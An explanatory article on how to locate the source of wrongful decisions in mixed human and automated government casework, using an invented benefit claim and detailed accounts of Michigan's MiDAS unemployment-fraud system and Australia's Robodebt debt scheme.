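# Tracing the source of a wrong decision in mixed human and automated casework

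## How software and staff decide a case together

Government agencies decide benefit claims, demand repayments and impose penalties in very large numbers, and software does much of that work. Casework means deciding such cases one by one under a public programme. Automated decision-making, a deliberately broad term, means using software to make all or part of a decision about a person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises Australian officials on preparing new legislation, lists five uses that the term covers. A computer may make the decision, recommend one, support an official with commentary on the law, draft a preliminary assessment, or find some of the facts, for instance by matching data. An error in any of these uses can affect the person whose case is being decided.

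The Australian information commissioner's review, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, covered 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Such automation often leaves part of the work to caseworkers, the officials or contractors who handle individual cases. For example, Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* explains that the computer checks the criteria for the Winter Heating Payment and makes the award to anyone who meets them, while caseworkers deal with manual applications.

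When an agency wrongly accuses, charges or cuts off someone, the error may come from the law, the policy, the program, the data or the staff, and often comes from several of these.

### One claim from statute to appeal

Ruth, an invented claimant in an invented scheme, works in a hospital laundry and rents a flat. She receives a housing supplement of £300 a month, and her employer pays her £1,200 every four weeks. In December the agency wrongly demands that she repay October's £300.

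The chain behind the decision starts with a statute. The one in Ruth's case entitles a tenant to the supplement for any calendar month in which the tenant earns less than £1,500, counting wages in the month when the work was done. Ruth earned £1,200 for 28 days, which comes to about £1,329 for the 31 days of October, so she qualified. A legislature can make a mistake at this stage by leaving out an exception that fairness requires. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives a Dutch example in which a prosecutor could once reduce a traffic fine if a road sign had been missing, but no longer could under the law of 1990.

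Next, a department writes a policy guide to explain the statute to staff. Rewording "wages earned in the month" as "wages received in the month" changes who qualifies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, states that legislation prevails over policy. The reworded version is therefore wrong, even if staff follow it faithfully.

Analysts then turn the statute and guide into business rules, written instructions that a program can apply as conditions. One rule is "if wages exceed the limit, recover the month's payment." But Ruth's statute provides only that the agency *may* recover it. The word "may" creates a discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes, and someone must actually consider using it. The analysts have left that discretion out of the rule. Bovens and Zouridis report a real case in which designers of the Dutch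 student grants system wrote one reading of the travel-expenses rules into the algorithm, and the administrative court did not accept that reading. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to cite, beside each business rule, the section of the Act it comes from.

Suppose the limit rose from £1,300 to £1,500 in July, but the programmer's code still holds the old figure. Nobody would find the error by reading the business rules, which are correct. The Ombudsman recommends involving policy staff in test cases. It also recommends that systems keep earlier versions of the rules, because an agency that makes a decision in December about October may have to apply the law as it stood in October.

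Ruth's wage data comes from the tax office, which records wages by date of payment. Her paydays fell on 1 and 29 October, so the file shows £2,400 for the month. That figure is correct for tax but wrong for the supplement. The Ombudsman says agencies should agree on terms such as "income" and "spouse" before they connect their systems. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found Dutch agencies reusing data that meant only approximately the same thing. When an agency there retracted a decision it had stored as a code, nobody could delete the code, and staff could only add a note that it was inaccurate.

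Few agencies can check every file by hand, so a program selects some. It may rank cases by a risk score, a number produced by a model or a set of rules. Ruth's recorded wages doubled from September to October, which raised her score. The error was to treat an ordinary payroll pattern as a sign of concealment. The error spreads if the agency also labels her file, for example as "suspected fraud", and other offices or programs act on that label.

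The case now appears on a caseworker's screen, which shows £2,400 beside the limit and a demand ready to send. The caseworker approves the demand without asking for a payslip.

The notice gives Ruth the sum and the due date but not the wages figure, so she cannot see what to dispute. Bovens and Zouridis report a worse, real case, in which the Dutch agency for traffic fines at first left its telephone number off its penalties because it believed the public should not be able to contact it at all.

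If Ruth appeals, a reviewer may just check the same £2,400 figure and confirm the demand. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) strongly emphasizes this last step, arguing that an effective appeal procedure forces an agency to bear part of the cost of its own errors.

The nine steps fall into five layers where a fault can occur: law and policy; business rules and code; data, including scores and labels; staff; and notice and appeal. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) describe a process that starts earlier, with the decision to commission a system, and ends later, with the audits that follow its use. They write mainly about systems that learn from data, and note that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or the assumptions its designers made.

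### Street, screen and system

Software once handled fewer of the steps in this chain. Bovens and Zouridis traced the change in Dutch student grants and traffic fines and named its stages. The first was the "street-level bureaucracy" described by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, in which officials meet the public and have wide discretion. The early grants office worked this way. Its officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Occasionally the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could also pay for an education.

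Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the officers still carried formal responsibility, but they did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection. In a system-level bureaucracy, staff no longer type in the data, because applicants and other agencies supply it. The organisation's central staff are those who design, link and maintain its systems.

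Discretion has moved to designers and legal specialists, who decide what a vague term means but never see an individual case. Bovens and Zouridis see some benefit in this. An applicant's sewing or car no longer affects a grant, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But a designer's mistake recurs in every case with the same facts. A caseworker can make an allowance for one person, but *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* points out that an agency can soften a coded rule only by redesigning the system.

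Zouridis and colleagues later reported that the computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had international aspects and the database lacked the information. Software also processed about 90% of some 11 million annual tax returns without an official, and fraud-risk rules set aside the remainder for officials to review. Software therefore influences even the human decisions by selecting which cases people see. The decision rules were "virtually untraceable" because the software had grown by additions over many years, and IT experts could not isolate the rules from the rest of the process.

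Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that operational staff in organisations that automate decisions keep some room for interpretation, so automation hides discretion more than it moves it elsewhere. Staff who enter data can still shape the result. An investigator therefore cannot tell whether anyone exercised judgement in a case just from knowing that a computer issued the decision or that an official approved it.

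### Cause, answerability and blame

The question "Whose fault was it?" combines three others: what caused the error, who is legally answerable for it, and who deserves blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

A cause of an error need not be the only cause, the most important one, or a person. The date format in the tax office's file, for example, is one cause of Ruth's demand.

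Legal rules often settle in advance who is answerable for a decision. Porter and colleagues cover criminal and civil liability but not public law, which governs most disputes over benefits. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires any provision that authorises automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. This is usually a minister or the head of an agency, and the law typically treats the computer's decision as that person's own. Under such a law, the head of Ruth's agency would answer for a demand that he or she had never seen. Ruth would then know whom to challenge, but not where the error arose.

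A person can cause harm without deserving blame. According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame only if they were a cause of the harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or a standard of care. No program can meet all four conditions. A caseworker with four minutes for each file and no power to request payslips meets the first and perhaps none of the others, while the manager who set that time limit may meet them all. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human operator tends to be blamed for a wider failure, an effect known as the "moral crumple zone", and that people higher up can avoid blame by pointing to the complexity of the system. Mistaking a statement about cause for an accusation also does harm. They quote NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to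 avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers make this mistake.

### The but-for test

Lawyers commonly test for cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. In casework, the equivalent question is whether the decision would have been right if one particular thing had been different.

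Had the tax office supplied wages by period of work, the program would have compared £1,329 with £1,500 and issued no demand. The data mismatch therefore passes the test, and so does the caseworker's omission, since a payslip would have exposed the error. The uninformative notice fails the test because the decision was already wrong when the agency sent the notice, but it may still explain why the decision stood for months.

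An investigator who uses the test alone will count too many things as faults. Ruth would have received no demand if the laundry had paid her monthly, yet her employer did nothing wrong. A fault must be both a cause and a departure from what the law or someone's duty required.

The test is also vague about what should replace the thing removed. A caseworker who follows the policy guide to the letter would still send the demand if the guide does not mention payslips, while one who telephones the employer would not. An investigator has to state which substitute they are assuming and why that is the standard to expect.

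It can also be hard to prove that a particular failure changed the outcome. The encyclopedia gives the case of a sailor who drowned after someone had destroyed the life preserver on a tug, where the question is whether anyone would have thrown it in time. An agency that kept the data and the version of the rules can run its program again, but it can't test what would have happened if a caseworker had made a telephone call. Cobbe and colleagues also caution that incomplete records can suggest that the problem lies in the wrong place. If Ruth's file holds the caseworker's approval but no record of how the tax office dated her wages, the caseworker will seem to be at fault.

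The most serious difficulty arises when two faults are each enough to produce the error. For example, the program may still use the old limit of £1,300, and the caseworker may approve whatever it proposes.

| Wages figure used | Limit in the program | Result for October |
|---|---|---|
| £1,329 (correct) | £1,500 (correct) | No demand |
| £2,400 (wrong) | £1,500 (correct) | Wrongful demand |
| £1,329 (correct) | £1,300 (wrong) | Wrongful demand |
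| £2,400 (wrong) | £1,300 (wrong) | Wrongful demand |

Ruth's case is now the bottom row. The demand still goes out if only the wages or only the limit is corrected, so by the but-for test neither fault caused it, which is absurd. Legal theorists have an alternative test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts a condition as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result but would not be sufficient without it. The wrong wages figure is above both the old and the correct limit, and the old limit is below both the wrong and the correct wages figure, so both faults count as causes. An agency therefore cannot rule out a fault as a cause just because the error persists after that fault is repaired.

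### Six views and four public cases

Accounts of large-scale failure in casework tend to blame one layer of the process. Those that blame the software hold that it did something nobody should have let it do, and that repairing it would have prevented the harm. The best fit for this view is MiDAS, the system through which the US state of Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Many of them had wages or tax refunds seized.

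Others look for the source of the error in the policy the program carried out. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to unlawfully claim debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients.

Even when a law is sound, the code written to apply it can leave out part of it. Between 2022 and 2024 Australian authorities unlawfully cancelled the income support of more than 900 job-seekers under an automated penalty system.

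Those who blame data and labels cite the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that left many in severe debt.

The caseworker view holds that a person stood between the software's output and the claimant and should have stopped the error. No public case in this group is specific to this view, but it applies to every arrangement that relies on a human check. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* raises the main doubt, which is that a human reviewer may lend legitimacy to the system's output instead of correcting it.

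A sixth view is that no single part is at fault. It draws on system safety research, which treats harm as the result of interactions among many people, organisations and machines. Ruth's demand could arise this way if the program had the correct limit. The tax office recorded her wages properly for its own purposes, the program compared the two numbers it had, and the caseworker did what the guide required.

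## Fault in the program: Michigan's MiDAS

In March 2011 Michigan's Auditor General reported that mistakes and fraud at the state's unemployment office had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Five months later the state hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to build a new system for unemployment benefits, including fraud investigation. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency and managed the project. The new system, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost about $47 million and went live on 1 October 2013.

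Until August 2015, MiDAS could open a fraud case, decide it and start collecting money from the claimant without a caseworker. People who blame the program argue that no such program could do this job. Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only by making an intentional misrepresentation that leads to an overpayment, and MiDAS could not establish what a claimant intended.

### From mismatch to seizure

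*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the procedure step by step. Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported to the agency every two weeks. MiDAS compared the two and flagged anyone whose employer had paid wages in a quarter when that person also drew benefits. Someone who drew benefits while out of work in January and had a job in March would be flagged without having done anything wrong.

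The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer had not, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks. The same court noted in 2018 that MiDAS did this even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income for some of those weeks. Khadija Cole's file showed wages of $733.45 and an overpayment of $362 in every week from early April to late June 2014. A former employer's objection, for instance that the claimant had resigned, could also lead to a fraud case.

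MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Its title referred to "Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification", and the word "fraud" did not appear anywhere on the form, as Judge Batchelder pointed out in her dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (available on FindLaw). The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS disregarded a "no". The second was why the claimant had believed they were entitled to benefits. The claimant's choice from the eight answers offered for this question determined the outcome.

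| Reply to the second question | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
| I needed the money | Found fraud |
| Someone else reported for me, or filed my claim for me | Found fraud |
| I had not yet received my pay, I reported net pay instead of gross, I did not understand how to report, or I thought my employer reported for me | Found an overpayment by mistake and required repayment |
| Other | Stopped deciding the case automatically |
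| No reply in time | Found fraud |

None of the eight answers let claimants say that they had met the conditions for benefits.

Most of the harm came from the problem in the last row of the table. Claimants had 10 days to return the questionnaire online or 14 days by post, and if they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. The US Department of Labor found that most of the fraud cases it examined were based on an unreturned questionnaire.

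Claimants had many innocent reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it contacted people who had long since stopped drawing benefits. Those who had chosen email received a message telling them to check their online account, without saying why. MiDAS sent letters to the rest at their last address on file. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency did not correct its records, and MiDAS kept sending letters to the same address. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires went to a house that she testified she had left in 2011. Some claimants were partly at fault for not replying. Claimants had a duty to keep their addresses current, and Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails.

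MiDAS usually made its findings at night and then issued three documents. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The second, which had the same title and form number, stated without giving grounds that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. The third stated the amount the agency claimed. The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice if the overpayment was under $500, and interest ran at 1% a month. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 for the penalty.

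A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand, then had the state and federal tax authorities divert the claimant's refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk before reconsidering her case in October 2016.

### What auditors and appeal judges found

FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the Auditor General had concluded the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. The audit, published that April, placed this failure in its most serious category, along with the failure to obtain or consider supporting information. A less serious finding concerned returned mail, which the auditor had already raised in July 2015. Judge Batchelder cites another audit finding that the agency left more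 than 90% of calls to the number on its notices unanswered.

The Labor Department had gone further in November 2015, concluding that the agency was breaking federal law. The agency had found fraud without any staff member assessing credibility or intent, and had sometimes relied on estimated wages. Its questionnaires gave claimants few ways to explain themselves and did not clearly state why the agency suspected them.

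Unlike Ruth's notice, Michigan's first notice came before the decision, and failure to answer it decided the case. The poor notice therefore helped cause the wrong finding.

Some claimants had replied to the agency, but MiDAS could not read their replies. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes two such cases, using records that the *Detroit Free Press* obtained under the state's freedom of information law. Nathan Gazza had faxed his form to the agency, where it went into a separate store of scanned documents. A judge found in January 2015 that MiDAS could not read that store, so nobody processed his information. In a similar case in July 2014, another judge blamed the fraud notice on the system's "inability to read fact-finding information".

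Other evidence seems to have disappeared when the agency moved its records from a 30-year-old mainframe. Robert Kester accurately reported quitting his job in August 2013, weeks before MiDAS went live. MiDAS still found that he had committed fraud, and the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that he had not. CSG reported in May 2014 that the documents behind the allegations in many converted cases no longer existed.

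This is the best evidence of a fault in the program in the ordinary sense, because the software failed to do something its owners wanted it to do. It is unknown how many findings this fault explains. In 2017, agency officials would neither confirm nor deny a conversion problem.

### What the 93% figure counts

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that the agency overturned 93% of the cases it re-examined. The agency did this review itself, with oversight from the Labor Department, and finished it in November 2016. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported the 93% figure for 22,427 cases, and the Associated Press (2017) gave the exact count as 20,965 findings overturned and 1,462 upheld. Judge Batchelder's dissent credits the review to the Auditor General, but the agency's own statement and the news reports of the time do not.

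In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency described the cases it had reviewed in 2016 as those the computer had decided by itself, so they were not a random sample. The 93% figure therefore does not cover cases in which staff took part, where the later error rate was much lower. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it too broadly, to more than 60,000 findings.

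"Wrong" here means that the finding of fraud did not stand, though the person could still have been overpaid. After completing a wider review in August 2017, the agency said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In other cases, employers' quarterly figures included wages the claimant had earned outside the weeks of the claim. Both kinds of reversal support the charge against MiDAS, because the penalty depended on intent, but only the second shows that the person owed nothing.

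The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the wider review counted 40,195 computer-only findings and reversed 85% of them. If these include the original 22,427, about 74% of the rest were reversed. But "computer-only" had no settled definition. The 40,195 findings make up 64% of the 62,784 cases in the review, whereas in connection with an earlier lawsuit the agency had estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might have resulted from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication".

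The Auditor General's figure covers only benefit claims that people had appealed. As Bridge Michigan reported, the auditor found in February 2016 that just 8% of these claims involved fraud. Judges made those decisions, and they saw only claimants who had learned of the accusation in time and chosen to fight it. People with good evidence were probably more likely to appeal. The agency often lost other appeals too. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that judges sided with it in 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud.

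Two less exact totals are also in use. Many news reports say "20,000 people", which is close to the number of findings overturned in the first review, though one person could have several findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) gives 40,000 as the number of people whose cases were under review, before anyone knew how many findings were wrong. The agency's final count was 49,910 people with at least one fraud case. The district court later wrote of 67,740 individuals, but that number is one more than the sum of the 62,784 cases reviewed and the 4,955 settled on appeal, so it probably counts cases.

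### What the agency had ordered

FAST argued in its defence that it had built what its client asked for, and much of the evidence supports this claim. In its request for proposals, the state asked for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and make automatic decisions when someone had not answered a questionnaire.

The agency then gave FAST its business rules, including the rule on silence, as logic trees, which are chains of if-then conditions. FAST wrote the code. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, Clayton Tierney, who led the project for the agency, testified that the agency alone controlled what the trees did. The MiDAS specification let the agency choose whether each type of issue would be decided by the software, by staff guided by the software, or by staff alone.

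The agency also did not adopt two safeguards that CSG had recommended, which were to have an examiner review each decision the system proposed and to make clear in the questionnaire that it concerned fraud. It did adopt CSG's proposal to average wages when neither employer nor claimant gave usable figures. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency who later ran its policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud trees and that nobody acted on his advice.

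Michelle Davison's case helps to separate the effect of the agency's rule from that of the software, because a person following the rule reached the same result as the software would have. MiDAS kept a log of each case, which showed "batch" when the software had moved the case to a new stage and a user name when a member of staff had. In the relevant part of Davison's log, "batch" appears once, beside a preliminary step. An examiner swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved the decision. He found fraud after Davison did not return her questionnaire.

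Critics see a financial motive. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Kohl writes that the state laid off many of the agency's staff in favour of computerised processes, and that its fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the launch. By 2016 the fund held about $155 million, and Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the legislature had just taken $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

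These sums gave the state a reason not to look closely at its findings. They are weaker evidence that the state planned to accuse innocent people, because the fund also took in penalties for real fraud. Part of the growth also reflects the size of the penalty, which was set by statute. The legislature later cut it from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

FAST's defence therefore applies to the rule on silence, which produced most of the findings that the Labor Department examined, but not to the unread faxes and missing records, since nobody had ordered those.

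### Agency, officials and vendors in court

Claimants sued the agency in state court and its officials and contractors in federal court. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), three of them argued that the agency had violated their right to due process, meaning fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the court ruled for them by four votes to three. People may now claim damages from the state for such a violation unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The state paid because it was legally answerable for the decisions, but a settlement does not establish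 which layer failed.

The federal case, which Cahoo and others brought in 2017 against three contractors and nineteen agency staff, came closer to dividing the fault. In 2020 Judge David Lawson declined to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had flagged, because the system's faults had not harmed them all in the same way. Some had received confusing notices and others none, averaged wages affected only some of them, and the role of staff varied from case to case. The judge thought that people accused solely for not replying might have made a workable group, but he found the plaintiffs in that position unsuitable to represent it because they had left the lawsuit off their lists of assets when they filed for bankruptcy.

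In *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the 2021 ruling on who should face trial, the same judge applied the but-for test to the two remaining contractors. He reasoned that the agency could not have developed MiDAS without CSG's research, advice and management. CSG had also helped write the request for proposals, so it could have foreseen the results. FAST had a better argument because it had little say over policy. But it had agreed to develop the notice templates and make them comply with legal requirements on delivery, and witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the text.

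The judge also rejected FAST's argument that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Michigan law at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and he held that a computer program was clearly not a representative. His ruling allowed a jury to consider the claims against both companies but did not find either liable. Those claims were still pending in June 2023.

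Judge Lawson dismissed the claims against three managers because the evidence did not show that they had approved the forms or policies. Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, remained in the case. Moffett-Massey's name appeared on the forms under the words "authorized by". The benefits side of MiDAS was largely in place when she took over, but she had the power to change it.

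The federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2023 by two votes to one. US law gives officials "qualified immunity", which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Only four plaintiffs remained by the time of the ruling. Each had lost money months or years after the agency issued its notices, and had a right to appeal in the meantime. The majority knew of no case that clearly forbade this, and it did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. It agreed that a program should not make findings about a claimant's intent, but said it would have ruled the same way if staff had done every step by hand. Judge Batchelder thought a jury should decide what the two officials had known and approved.

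### Replacing MiDAS

Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The agency kept the rest of MiDAS for another eleven years. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) added requirements for notice and examination before a fraud finding, and the agency may no longer base a finding solely on a discrepancy a computer has identified.

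Programming errors continued, sometimes in claimants' favour. A later state audit found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low in about half of cases and might have missed $840 million, as Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. The auditors attributed this to incorrect programming of MiDAS. In its reply, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic era issues* (2023), the agency promised that a new computer system would make such problems easier to fix.

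The agency hired Deloitte to build that system and hoped to have it running by 2025. It launched on 9 November 2026 under the name MiUI, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that MiUI completely replaces the old system and automates routine tasks so that staff can focus more on complex claims. Claimants now report weekly instead of every two weeks. The agency closed its offices, website and phone lines for the week before the launch to transfer historical and current records, Briscoe (2026) writes in *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*. Appeal judges began to find records missing after the equivalent transfer in 2013.

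## Fault in the policy: Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated many welfare debts by spreading a person's wages evenly over a year or part of one, as MiDAS sometimes did with a quarter's wages. Social security law did not let the government prove a debt this way. People who blame the policy argue that the software did what a government department had designed it to do, so it would have produced unlawful debts even without bugs.

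Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services paid benefits, recovered debts and ran the software, while the Department of Social Services handled law and policy. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the actions of both in July 2023.

### How averaging produces a debt

According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Human Services obtained from the tax office the wages each employer had reported for a person and compared them with the income that person had declared while on benefits. If the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the system divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It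 then worked out how much benefit the person should have received in each fortnight and claimed back anything paid above that amount.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. The job then ends, and the person receives benefits and earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights. Assume a simplified income test in which the first A$150 of earnings each fortnight does not affect the benefit and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

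| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Reduction using averaged earnings | No benefit paid | A$425 |

The year's wages come to A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Under the simplified test, earnings of A$1,000 reduce the benefit by half of A$850, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights the system calculates a debt of A$5,525, although the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, here A$552.50.

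Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have placed all the wages in the first 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have been enough for casual workers, whose pay may change every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging can also be wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

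### An unlawful instruction

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on their actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The Act allows averaging income in a few specified circumstances. Before Robodebt, Human Services occasionally used averaging, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Robodebt broke the law by treating an average as sufficient proof of a debt.

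Human Services had reason to doubt the method before it built the online system. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records an analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. The method was therefore unreliable even when the software worked correctly, although the figure includes differences of any size and does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

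The best evidence that the policy was at fault comes from the scheme's first year. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff handled the cases and, as the system later did, used the tax office's figures to raise a debt if the person did not respond. The method therefore produced unlawful debts even when caseworkers applied it. Similarly, a Michigan examiner who followed his agency's rule on non-response made the same finding that MiDAS would have produced.

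In RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, RMIT researcher Nataliya Ilyushina also argues that the failure lay in people's judgement about what a machine could do, not in the machine. But this leaves open whose judgement was at fault, because not all the ministers who approved the scheme knew that it relied on averaging.

### From legal advice to Cabinet

The idea came from a Human Services branch under pressure to check more cases. In June 2014 the branch wrote that legislation was no obstacle, citing a section of the Act that permits averaging only in particular circumstances. The two officers most involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful.

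Late in 2014, Social Services lawyers who knew the Act advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The department's policy staff agreed.

In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services responsible for checking payments. He replied with a draft brief for ministers that no longer mentioned averaging or a change in the law. Social Services objected again. The final brief warned that the plan would need new legislation, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments would work on the necessary changes to law and policy.

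By 3 March Human Services had prepared a proposal for Cabinet, which stated that no legislation was required and that the way the government assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change. The proposal did not mention averaging. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March.

The Royal Commission rejected the possibility that officials had made the new wording true by dropping averaging in those few weeks, because the proposal's figures had hardly changed. It still provided for 866,857 reviews, and its expected gross savings had fallen only slightly, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that the plan had fundamentally changed. Making it lawful would have required a bill to change the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have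 met opposition in parliament.

The code therefore "worked as ordered" only in the sense that it did what Human Services had planned. Cabinet had approved a document which stated that the way debts were calculated would not change. An investigator who compared the software only with the Cabinet papers might have concluded that the programmers had departed from their instructions.

### Why the scheme lasted four years

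Human Services tested the scheme on 2,600 people in mid-2015, and about 60% of them did not respond. Because a missing reply led to averaging, the department could have predicted that the full online system would produce many averaged debts. It launched that system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

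That month the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate the scheme, including whether it complied with the law. Officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then obtained a second opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. The lawyer wrote that Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case in support. Social Services sent the Ombudsman only this second opinion.

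The Ombudsman discovered the omission because Human Services had separately given him the brief Morrison signed, with its warning about legislation. When he asked about it, Social Services handed over the 2014 advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax office's figures. The original plan had already allowed this.

In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised how the system worked but did not question its legality. After examining the business rules, he concluded that they accurately captured "the legislative and policy requirements". The rules did match the policy, but the policy itself conflicted with the Act. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

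People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because tribunal members held that an average could not by itself prove a debt. One such decision, on 8 March 2017, applied to Robodebt cases generally. Human Services obeyed the tribunal's order in each case, did not appeal, and kept using averages. Its arrangements with Social Services required it to pass on decisions that raised a significant point of law, but it rarely did. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, which made them easier to ignore. An appeal could therefore correct one person's debt without changing the rule that had produced it.

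In 2018 Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published an article attacking the legal basis of averaging. The article and another tribunal ruling led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August the firm sent draft advice that the Act did not permit this kind of averaging. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version.

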